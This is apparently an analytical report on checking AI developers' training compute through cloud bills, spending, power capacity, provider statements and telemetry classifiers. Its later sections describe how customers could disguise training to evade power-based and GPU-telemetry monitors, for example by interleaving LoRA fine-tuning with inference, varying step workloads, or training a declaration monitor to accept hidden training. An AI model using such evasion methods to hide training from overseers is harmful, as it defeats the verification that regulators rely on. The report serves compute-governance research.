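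Training compute depends on the hours supplied over a period, so a checker can calculate it without having to estimate year-end capacity. At $1.95 an hour, $2.5 billion buys about 1.28 billion H100-equivalent-hours. This avoids guessing how spending grew during the year, but the price is still uncertain.

### Testing the method on OpenAI

OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert these figures to chips, Epoch AI assumed that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a short delay for installation. The mix matters because newer chips do more computation with the same power. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt supports about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to match about 1,210 H100s.

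Epoch AI based its spending estimate on reported totals of $6.8 billion for 2024 and $16.3 billion for 2025. The table gives both sets of results in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| OpenAI's capacity | From spending | From power | Spending estimate relative to power estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 32% higher |
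| End of 2025 | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) | 1.74 million (1.24–2.17 million) | 6% lower |

The close match for 2025 is encouraging, but neither method counts chips, so both could be wrong. OpenAI did not say whether its gigawatts cover only the computing equipment or the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI considers the first reading much more likely, partly because the second gives a "surprisingly low" result of just over one million H100-equivalents. If the second reading is correct, the spending estimate is more than 50 per cent too high. If Epoch AI's expectations came partly from OpenAI's spending, the two methods are not fully independent and their agreement is weaker evidence.

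The larger gap for 2024 could have several causes. If OpenAI's spending grew smoothly, it had reached about $10.2 billion a year by the end of 2024. If that spending bought only 384,000 H100-equivalents, OpenAI paid about $3.03 an hour for each, well above the going price. The growth may also have come later in 2025, in which case annual spending was lower at the end of 2024.

The $6.8 billion total for 2024 is uncertain because it includes $2 billion for research computing that Epoch AI inferred from a reported $1 billion. If $1 billion was the full cost, the total falls to $5.8 billion and the spending estimate to about 460,000. Rounding adds a little more uncertainty, since 0.6 gigawatts could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65.

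Epoch AI prefers the power estimates because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity for the end of each year, whereas the spending estimates depend on how spending changed within the year.

### Why does Anthropic's spending look too low?

Anthropic's reported spending in 2025 was $6.8 billion, coincidentally the same as OpenAI's in 2024 and about 42 per cent of OpenAI's in 2025. But OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about 75 per cent of OpenAI's own.

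Epoch AI used the memo to estimate that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. A checker who instead assumed that Anthropic paid the same price as OpenAI and grew at the same pace would have taken 42 per cent of OpenAI's 1.64 million and got 684,000, which is 43 per cent below Epoch AI's estimate and outside its interval.

Epoch AI suggests four possible reasons for the mismatch: late growth, cheaper chips, differences in power efficiency, and accounting. Figures from Anthropic's share-sale filing now make it possible to check some of them.

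Growth late in the year explains part of it. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filings* (Reuters). The research firm Sacra gives $4.38 billion for the first nine months, which leaves about $2.95 billion, or 40 per cent of the year's spending, for the last three. If OpenAI's spending grew smoothly, it spent about $5.5 billion in those three months, and Anthropic spent about 54 per cent as much.

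Cheaper chips could explain most of the rest. Epoch AI's estimates give Anthropic 68 per cent as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI. Anthropic could have rented that many for 54 per cent of the money if it paid about a fifth less per H100-equivalent-hour. This is plausible because Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, another research firm, that one generation of Google's TPUs costs 44 per cent less per chip-hour to own and run than GB200s with similar performance. However, that is the owner's cost, and Google need not pass the saving on to Anthropic.

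Differences in chips' power efficiency have little effect on Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity. Amazon's Trainium2 chips provide fewer H100-equivalents per megawatt than the other chips Anthropic rents (754 against 977). But raising Trainium2's assumed share of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts from 20 to 80 per cent lowers the estimate by only 15 per cent, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

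The effect of accounting differences is harder to judge. The press figure of $6.8 billion was only 7 per cent below the one in the filing, so an inaccurate leak does not explain the mismatch between spending and capacity. Differences in who pays for the computing behind hosted models may even make the mismatch larger. Anthropic's bills include that computing, which is roughly 10 per cent of its total, while OpenAI's did not. Excluding it would lower Anthropic's share of spending further, though the 1.4 gigawatts might also include that capacity.

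The memo may also be wrong, because OpenAI was describing a rival to its own investors and had a reason to make Anthropic look small. If OpenAI understated Anthropic's capacity, the mismatch is larger. Epoch AI allowed for errors in both directions by using a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and that Anthropic was its only or main user. A site in Mississippi probably supplied Anthropic with about 200,000 more H100-equivalents. Together, the two sites come close to the 684,000 H100-equivalents implied by spending. The sites' total excludes any capacity Anthropic rented from Google and any of its Nvidia chips, so the simple spending estimate is probably less accurate than the memo's.

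### What did the leaked cloud bills show?

Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and critic of the AI industry, published two sets of leaked figures in late 2025. They are more detailed than annual totals but are still in dollars rather than hours.

The first set covers Anthropic's payments to AWS. Zitron's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* gives monthly amounts that total $1.36 billion in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. He attributes them to sources with direct knowledge of the billing and says they are the final cash payments after discounts and credits. They cover everything Anthropic bought from AWS, including storage and databases, but nothing from Google Cloud. The article includes no response from Anthropic or Amazon.

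The later filing is compatible with these figures. AWS's $2.66 billion would be 61 per cent of the $4.38 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in those nine months, leaving $1.72 billion for Google and others. A leaked figure above $4.38 billion would have been hard to believe, but many other AWS totals would also fit, so the filing doesn't confirm the leak.

The monthly amounts can also be used to check Epoch AI's year-end rate. Anthropic paid AWS $176.1 million in December 2024 and $188.5 million in January 2025, an average rate of $2.19 billion a year, which is 61 per cent more than it paid AWS in 2024. Epoch AI's rate for Anthropic's whole cloud bill was 43 per cent above the annual total. If the whole bill had grown like the AWS part, the year-end rate would have been about $4 billion and the capacity about 236,000 H100-equivalents instead of 209,000. The higher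 capacity estimate is still well within Epoch AI's interval.

These spending figures do not separate training from inference, and Zitron wrote that it was impossible to tell how much of Anthropic's computing went to each. Anthropic's AWS bill rose by 35 per cent between August and September 2025, to $518.9 million. Zitron thought heavy use by customers was the likely cause, but added that training runs for two new models might have contributed. The Information had reported that Anthropic spent $1.5 billion on servers for training in 2024, which was more than its entire AWS bill that year. If both figures are right, at least some of the training took place outside AWS.

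The second set of figures covers OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* says documents show that OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on inference there in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment to the *Financial Times*, and The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* notes that the figures had no official confirmation.

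These figures conflict with earlier reports. Epoch AI's breakdown for 2024 lists $1.8 billion for inference, less than half the amount in the documents. If the documents are right and total spending was still $6.8 billion, research and training cost about $3 billion instead of $5 billion. If the total was instead too low, adding the missing inference spending would bring it to almost $8.8 billion.

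The figures also conflict for 2025. If OpenAI had spent only as much on inference in the last three months of the year as in the previous three, its total for the year would have been $12.3 billion. That is about three-quarters of $16.3 billion, the figure Epoch AI used for OpenAI's spending on all computing, but Epoch AI attributes about half of that spending to research and development. Zitron could not reconcile the documents with the earlier reports either. One possible reason is that companies define inference costs differently. For example, Tom's Hardware's analysis of Anthropic's accounts lists free access to Claude separately from the cost of serving paying customers.

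The Azure documents contain even less information about training than the AWS bills do. Zitron says he does not have figures for OpenAI's training spending. Villpress' *OpenAI Leaked Documents Reveal the Scale of Its Payments to Microsoft* cites a TechCrunch source who said Microsoft credits mostly covered OpenAI's training, while OpenAI paid for inference in cash. If so, a record of cash payments would include most of the inference spending but omit most of the training spending.

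### How large an error is normal?

An error of about a third in either direction is normal for a careful estimate based on annual spending. In the two OpenAI comparisons, the figures differ by 6 and 32 per cent. Epoch AI's intervals for its spending estimates are wider, extending 30 to 41 per cent below the central figure and 43 to 53 per cent above it.

Errors can be larger when a checker uses a price from another company or year. Applying OpenAI's price and growth to Anthropic gives a result 43 per cent below the estimate from power, and applying a 2024 price to SpaceX's monthly fee gives one 66 per cent above the assumed chip count. These comparisons cover only a few contracts and companies, and none uses an exact chip count.

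Prices may be an even bigger problem in 2026. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Sacra, and attributed a fall in its profit margin mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term computing. If that computing cost twice as much per hour as the rest, dividing the whole bill by the ordinary hourly price would overestimate the hours by 34 per cent.

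Even a perfect estimate would show only how much computing was available, not how much was used. Epoch AI says it counts rented chips as "used" even if some are occasionally idle, and that it does not model utilisation. Future spending will be no better a guide to use. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, Anthropic has at least $269 billion of take-or-pay commitments to three cloud companies, which means it must pay whether or not it uses the computing.

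An error of a third in estimated computing capacity hardly matters for some questions. If Anthropic had put all 209,000 H100-equivalents into one training run at the end of 2024, at 35 per cent utilisation of the H100's 16-bit peak, it would have reached the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 16 days. It would have taken 23 days at the low end of Epoch AI's interval and 11 at the high end. Anthropic could therefore, in principle, have passed the threshold within a month anywhere in that range, though its spending does not show whether it trained a model that large.

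## Do the bills cover all of a developer's compute?

A usage export covers only one provider's machines, so it can be exact to the hour and still leave out much of a developer's computing. Annual spending is a rougher guide, but it includes every supplier the company paid. If the leaked AWS bills are right, AWS received about 61 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025. Even a perfect AWS export for those months would not have covered the rest. Other leading developers mostly use chips that belong to their parent companies, and there may be no bill for those chips.

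### Who rents, and who uses a parent's chips?

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, published in September 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' chips, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, mostly uses SpaceX's Colossus sites. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates of each developer's compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. The lists of outside providers are current to mid-November 2026 and include some that have not yet delivered any chips.

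| Developer | Computing | Main source | Known outside providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, TensorWave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google | SpaceX |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda, Fluidstack, Volta |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta | Google, Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius |
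| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | SpaceX | Oracle |

The three developers with parent companies had about half of the combined total. For DeepMind, the closest equivalent to a bill is Google's own record of the chips it allocated to the lab, and no outside customer has a reason to dispute that record.

Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing went to Google Cloud in 2025. Some of that half supports DeepMind's work, because Google Cloud runs Gemini for businesses, and some of the internal half goes to other Google products. A checker therefore can't work out DeepMind's share from this split alone. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's work takes 35 per cent of the Cloud half and 57 per cent of the internal half, or 46 per cent overall, with a plausible range of 32 to 67 per cent. With an allocation record, a checker could use the actual share instead of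 this estimate.

Meta has signed contracts with four clouds, but even a full set of their bills would have covered little of its lab's computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four supplied only about 91,000 of the lab's one million H100-equivalents, or about 9 per cent, and possibly none. At xAI, how much the bills cover depends on the model. The company trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s at Oracle in 2024, so Oracle should have a record of that work, but most of xAI's computing since then has come from Colossus.

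### How complete are the public lists?

In September, Epoch AI named Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's principal providers. On 16 November, Dina reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026) that TensorWave would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years. Outsiders have to piece together the list of OpenAI's providers from such reports because the company has no public filing of its own, as AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) points out.

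Anthropic has a public filing, but it names only some of its suppliers. Tom's Hardware listed nine arrangements from the filing in a table, and noted that the filing mentions other deals without describing them. The table has no entry for CoreWeave, or for Fluidstack, a specialist cloud with which Anthropic has a $50 billion deal. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*, Anthropic has signed dozens of contracts with cloud companies, chip makers, data-centre start-ups and former cryptocurrency miners.

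New suppliers can also appear quickly. *Reports* (Kobie, 2026) covered Anthropic's six-year, 460-megawatt deal with Nscale two months before the public filing named it. The same month, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a six-year contract with Volta. A regulator that listed cloud providers in early July would not have known to include Volta.

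Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by more than $200 billion. AIStockWire counted $671.5 billion in mid-November, Tom's Hardware added up $782 billion to $807 billion from the October filing, and The Indian Express gave $895.4 billion, citing the prospectus. A checker couldn't use these totals to show that the list of suppliers is complete. The gaps don't prove that a supplier is missing either, because the totals treat minimum payments, maximum payments and equipment leases differently.

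Suppliers' filings are little help with the biggest deals. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that Anthropic's two largest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of larger totals, while the smaller SpaceX contract has its own entry.

### Why isn't one provider's statement enough?

A cloud provider can't see what a developer does elsewhere, so its total is only a lower limit on the compute available to that developer.

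Suppose a developer rents 25 million H100-hours from each of three providers. Even at the H100's 16-bit peak, 25 million hours come to 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so each provider could truthfully say that no 16-bit run on its machines alone had passed the American threshold. Together the providers supplied 75 million hours, which at 40 per cent utilisation come to 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold. The same problem arises if the developer has three accounts with one provider and the provider reports on each account separately.

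The rate of use matters as well as the total. Twenty-five million H100-hours could be 11,600 H100s for 90 days or 2,900 for a year, and a provider that reported only customers with more than 10,000 chips would leave out the customer with 2,900. With dates and chip counts from every provider, a checker could work out how many chips the developer had at any one time.

A pre-training run is hard to divide among distant sites because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, since separate copies of a model can generate attempts in different places. Developers also have ordinary commercial reasons to spread their work around. Anthropic has built software that distributes workloads across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Anthropic therefore probably has the most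 complete record of its own usage, and a checker would use the providers' records to test parts of that record.

### What if the chips don't come from a cloud?

Some of Anthropic's future computing may never appear on a cloud bill. The company's prospectus describes a shift from a cloud-only model to dedicated data centres and directly leased chips, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be*. Equipment leases with Broadcom, which co-develops Google's TPUs, account for about $161 billion in rent, or a fifth of the total that Tom's Hardware calculated.

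Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes one of Anthropic's leases. A company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the debt. The leasing company needs to know which racks it owns and whether Anthropic has paid, but it doesn't need to meter accelerator-hours.

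Other companies may run the data centres a developer uses. According to UA.News, under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the property, power and data-centre operations while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. The operator might know how much electricity the racks drew, and the leasing company might know when the racks arrived, but perhaps only Anthropic would have a log of the jobs. A checker could still use the number of racks and their delivery dates to calculate the most computing they could have supplied.

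Chip type is also becoming a less reliable clue to which cloud provider a developer uses. *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings* (Nellis, October 2026) reported that Oracle would start offering Google's TPUs, so a developer that trains on TPUs need not be a Google Cloud customer. Oracle had also said that customers were increasingly paying for the chips. If a customer owns the chips in Oracle's data centre, its bill might cover only space, power and other services.

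### How can two true statements count the same chips twice?

The total will be too low if a provider is missing, and it can be too high if one cloud rents chips from another and resells them to the developer, because both may count the same chips. Epoch AI's reading of CoreWeave's accounts suggests that 72 per cent of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue came from Microsoft, and OpenAI is a customer of both companies. If Microsoft ran OpenAI's work on machines it rented from CoreWeave, each company could include those machines in its own statement about OpenAI. The revenue figures don't show whether this happened.

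In the invented ledger below, Cloud A owns 5,000 accelerators at Site 1. It rents 1,000 directly to a developer and 4,000 to Cloud B, which resells them to the same developer and also rents it 2,000 of its own at Site 2. The developer therefore has 7,000 accelerators. Each cloud reports every accelerator the developer had in September that the cloud owned or sold.

| Statement from | Site | Chips | Accelerator-hours |
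|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 1 | 0001–1000 | 720,000 |
| Cloud A | 1 | 1001–5000 | 2,880,000 |
| Cloud B | 1 | 1001–5000 | 2,880,000 |
| Cloud B | 2 | 5001–7000 | 1,440,000 |
| Sum of both statements | | | 7,920,000 |
| Sum without the duplicate | | | 5,040,000 |

Chips 1001 to 5000 appear in both statements, so the simple sum is 57 per cent too high. The identifiers have to come from the physical chips, as the manufacturer's serial numbers do, because two cloud providers may give the same machine different names in their billing systems.

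If the clouds can't provide serial numbers, a checker can compare sites and periods. Both statements list 4,000 accelerators at Site 1 for all of September, which suggests they are the same accelerators. This is less certain than matching serial numbers, since a large site could contain two separate groups of 4,000, but the contract between the clouds should show whether the statements overlap.

The clouds could also leave out the 4,000 resold chips. If Cloud A reported only its direct customers and Cloud B reported only chips it owned, neither would list the resold chips as the developer's. The total would be 2.16 million hours, 57 per cent too low. To avoid both errors, each provider could report all the chips it supplied directly to the developer, whoever owned them. Cloud A would then report 1,000 chips and Cloud B 6,000.

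### Resellers, affiliates and sublet capacity

A reseller buys capacity in its own name, so a cloud provider that searches its accounts for the developer may find nothing. The checker would need to ask the reseller which customers used the chips.

Affiliates cause a similar problem. In 2026, SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Epoch AI says that Cursor's and SpaceXAI's teams now develop models together. Cursor had its own AWS bills, some of which Zitron published alongside Anthropic's. If a checker asked AWS only about SpaceXAI, the answer could leave out computing that Cursor contributed to a joint model.

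Capacity that a developer or its parent rents to others has to be subtracted from the total. Epoch AI estimated that the two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. On the chip mix assumed earlier, Anthropic was renting about 516,000 of them, and Google's contract covers roughly 280,000 more from October. If the sites had not grown by then, SpaceXAI would have about 600,000 left, or 43 per cent, before any deduction for Reflection AI. Epoch AI's mid-2026 figure for SpaceXAI is higher, at about 1.1 million, but Epoch AI subtracted only Colossus 1 and made the estimate before Google's contract.

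A developer could understate its compute by claiming to have sublet more than it did. A checker should therefore deduct the sublet hours only if the other company confirms that it received them. If that company is also an AI developer, as Anthropic is, the checker should add those hours to that company's total.

### Which bill covers a model hosted by the cloud?

Anthropic pays for the computing that clouds use to host its models, whereas OpenAI did not before 2026. Suppose a developer uses 90 million accelerator-hours directly, and clouds use another 10 million to host its models. Its bills would cover 100 million hours under Anthropic's arrangement but only 90 million under OpenAI's pre-2026 arrangement.

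Epoch AI bases its estimate for Anthropic on the $360 million that the company reportedly paid cloud partners as their share of sales in 2025. If the partners kept 20 to 40 per cent, sales were between $900 million and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI settles on roughly $1 billion and concludes that hosted models took about 10 per cent of Anthropic's computing. Its high estimate for OpenAI is 25 per cent of the company's own capacity, which would be about 435,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

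Leaving hosted models out of both developers' totals makes the comparison fairer. Epoch AI adds that the developer may not control the chips that run these models, so it may not be able to move them to research. Anthropic's hosted models could be left out only if the provider listed their hours separately.

### What would a complete count need?

The developer would first have to declare all its providers, including resellers, companies that lease it equipment, companies that supply it with chips for free, and providers that serve its affiliates. Every provider on the list would then have to report for the same period and under the same counting rule, even if its answer was zero. Neither step would reveal a provider the developer had left off the list.

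A checker could look for compute missing from the bills by comparing the providers' invoices with the developer's total spending on computing. The comparison would have to be very precise. A 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation takes about 70 million H100-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. That is less than 2 per cent of the $7.33 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in 2025. Prepayments and credits could easily create a gap of that size even if no compute were hidden, and computing that an affiliate paid for might not appear in the developer's accounts at all.

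A regulator could also ask providers not on the list whether the developer was a customer. This should work for the large clouds, but nobody has a full list of the companies that own AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of the world's AI computing to "Other" owners.

Even a fairly small site could provide a significant amount of compute. Anthropic is now open to data centres of 50 megawatts, according to The Indian Express. If all that power went to GB200s and their supporting equipment, the site would match about 60,000 H100s by Epoch AI's figures. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks.

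## What could a provider truthfully sign?

A cloud provider can be more certain about what it supplied than about what the customer did with it. So if a regulator asks several providers for statements about the same developer, the wording has to separate supply from use. The table lists five statements a provider could sign, starting with the one it can support best.

| Statement | Record behind it | Confidence | What it reveals about the customer |
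|---|---|---|---|
| We charged this amount for this much capacity | Invoices, contract, order forms | Very high | Its prices and the length of its commitment |
| We allocated these chips, at these sites, on these dates | Assignment log, usage records | High | The size and timing of its cluster, which could help a rival predict its next model |
| The chips were this active | Power, network and chip measurements | High for activity, moderate for FLOP | How efficiently it uses its chips |
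| The work looked like training | Software that classifies those measurements | Moderate at best | How it divides its chips between development and serving users |
| The chips trained this model | The customer's declaration, or its code and data | Low without access to the code | The model's name, and possibly its design |

Heim and colleagues say that a customer could change its workload to make the power, network and chip measurements misleading, though this would probably slow the workload down.

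Providers normally can't inspect a customer's code and data, so they can only repeat what the customer told them about which model it trained. That would change if hardware that signs its own record of the work became practical.

Network records could let a provider sign a more useful statement, about the size of the customer's largest job. Machines that exchange a lot of data are probably working on the same job, even if the provider can't tell what the job is. Suppose the invented developer's largest group was 4,000 H100s working together for 62.5 days, or six million accelerator-hours. Even at the chips' FP8 peak, that job could not have exceeded 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold. The developer's whole allocation of 22 million hours could have reached 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the same speed, so the total alone would not have ruled out a run above the threshold. However,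 a developer can train one model in several successive jobs, so the model's total training compute could be higher than that of the largest job.

### What does training look like from outside?

In large-scale training, thousands of chips work in step. Each chip processes its share of a batch of data, then exchanges results with the others before they all start the next batch. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that the chips draw more power while calculating than while communicating, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites sudden swings of tens of megawatts across the data centre where Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B.

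Inference has a different pattern because the copies of a trained model that serve users don't need to exchange data. Power draw also varies within each request, since reading the prompt uses more of the chip's computing capacity than generating the reply.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues also expected a large training run to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant utilisation, with regular communication between machines and little traffic to or from the internet. A provider can look for all of these signs without reading the customer's data.

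But some inference looks like training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that running a finished model on a large batch of stored prompts, for example to evaluate it, may produce the same regular cycle. A developer could also hide some of the signs of training by adding machines gradually to avoid a sudden jump in power, or by using training methods that need less communication between chips.

### How reliable are the classifiers?

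In a 2024 review of the evidence, Heim and colleagues cited work on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains measurements from more than 3,000 workloads on AI chips. Classifiers trained on it had reached 95 per cent accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Identifying a model's architecture is a different task from telling training from inference.

Heim and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that such results would carry over to a commercial cloud. The researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than those of real customers. They had tested few kinds of hardware and few cluster sizes. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

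The more recent *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) deals directly with training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 workloads a total of 1,404 times on nine types of Nvidia GPU. They recorded nine basic measurements once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and the share of time the chip was busy. Collecting these doesn't slow the customer's work, whereas a more detailed monitoring tool they discuss makes a workload take at least 13 times as long.

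Their classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate at distinguishing training from other workloads. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other runs. Its accuracy stayed above 90 per cent when it was trained on data from one type of data-centre GPU and tested on another. This partly addresses the doubt about hardware, but Rahman and Tajdari ran all the workloads themselves, on machines with no more than eight GPUs.

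How much the errors matter depends on what the provider is signing. If it screened 1,000 jobs, of which 20 were training, the classifier would flag about 50 at these error rates, and 30 of those would be false alarms. The same classifier would be much better at estimating one large developer's total training hours. If the invented developer had 18 million active hours, of which 12 million were training, the classifier would label about 12.05 million as training, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. That assumes the errors are spread evenly over the hours, but in practice the classifier might get one large job entirely wrong.

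A provider can also choose the confidence threshold above which its classifier labels a job as training. Rahman and Tajdari expect cloud providers to set a high threshold, to avoid accusing honest customers, and regulators to prefer a low one, to avoid missing any training. A statement that "no training was detected" therefore means little unless the provider gives the threshold it used.

#### Reinforcement learning

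Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for measuring training compute this way, because a classifier may label the hours the model spends generating attempts as inference, even though they were part of training. Rahman and Tajdari do not include reinforcement learning in their list of training categories.

Suppose a developer uses 60 million hours for pre-training and 40 million for reinforcement learning, and three-quarters of the reinforcement learning hours are spent generating attempts. Its provider could truthfully sign a statement that 70 million hours looked like training, but this would leave out the 30 million hours spent generating attempts, which also helped to train the model. A safer statement would report all active hours and let the developer explain which ones were for serving users.

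#### Customers who disguise their work

Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. The evaders they considered included a cloud customer who controls its own programs but not the provider's underlying software. They tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. Detection fell below 90 per cent for only five families, but it was 43 per cent for the hardest one.

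In that case, the customer interleaved inference with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a similar disguise against a probe clamped around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. The probe took millions of readings a second, and their classifier was 97 per cent accurate at separating undisguised training, inference and non-AI work. A classifier trained without any disguised workloads caught 30 to 74 per cent of the disguised LoRA runs, and one whose training data included their three other disguises caught 48 to 88 per cent. Both ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the overall detection rate across 17 models. When Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the brief dip in power as the chip updates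 the model's parameters, the second classifier's detection rate rose to at least 98 per cent.

The four disguises tested reduced training speed by 28.1 to 69.3 per cent, so a customer would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many accelerator-hours to do the same training. For a run near 10^26 FLOP, those extra hours would be hard to miss in an allocation record. The more realistic danger is that a developer hides a smaller job, such as later fine-tuning, among a lot of inference.

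A provider could also measure power for a whole site instead of chip by chip. Kimpson and colleagues simulated this and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each training step. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but a full day of readings was still enough to detect at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small training experiments, this kind of disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

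#### Checking a declaration

A provider may not need to recognise every kind of training if the customer declares what it is running. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one GPU while it was idle or running inference. A monitor then flagged anything that looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honestly declared work. A provider using this method could sign a narrower statement that the customer declared inference and the chips' activity matched that declaration.

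The match can fail if the customer secretly trains a model while the provider is recording the customer's supposed inference, because the monitor can learn to accept training. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recordings made the monitor completely miss one kind of hidden training, and it raised no alarms on honest work.

None of these four studies took measurements on a real cluster of thousands of chips. Under a September 2026 proposal for open telemetry, publicly funded computing centres would start to fill that gap by publishing measurements from their own training runs, labelled with what the chips were doing. Researchers could use these data to develop and compare classifiers. The centres could later add network monitoring, external power probes and signed measurements. The suggested starting point is Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200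 chips, which was used to develop the open model Apertus. Participation would be voluntary and an operator could still forge its readings, so the published data would help to test the methods but would not verify any commercial developer's claims.

### What do cloud companies say they can see?

Cloud trade bodies have said that providers can see much less than this research suggests. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that providers report foreign customers who used their services to train large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity. BSA (2024), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, replied that providers had a "lack of technical ability" to tell what customers use large amounts of compute for.

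Other groups made similar objections. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, described "strict practical limits" on monitoring and interpreting the software that customers run. USCBC (2024), the US-China Business Council, wrote that providers generally don't see their customers' workloads, for privacy and security reasons. Several associations signed CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which states that providers don't have ready access to information about customers' AI training practices.

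A month before the proposal, Heim and Egan (2023) had given the same department a very different account. They wrote in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment on export controls, that standard billing practices let providers monitor how much compute each customer uses.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Heim and Egan were writing about how much compute a customer uses, while the trade bodies were writing mainly about what the customer uses it for. BSA suggested limiting the reporting duty to customers with access to a very large, defined amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, which would work only if providers could estimate the amount.

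Heim and Egan's claim also needs qualifying because ordinary bills list hours rather than FLOP, and some take-or-pay bills don't list hours at all. Their argument that controls based on billing data don't require customers to give up any privacy holds only if the data stays with the provider. The provider already has the data, but a regulator or the public would learn something new from it.

The trade bodies were trying to avoid an expensive duty, so they had a reason to play down what providers can see. In six interviews, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect measurements of clusters and individual machines and use them to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. That is hard to reconcile with having no visibility. Still, a provider may need more confidence to report a customer to the government than to adjust its own service.

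i2Coalition's preferred solution was to let providers rely on customers' own certifications that they were not training a model covered by the rule. This would add nothing to a check on training compute, because the checker already has the developer's word and would receive it again on the provider's letterhead. Heim and colleagues propose that the provider collect a declaration and compare it with its records. For example, a customer might declare that it trained several small models instead of one large one, and the provider would investigate if the measurements didn't fit.

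### A useful statement and a vague one

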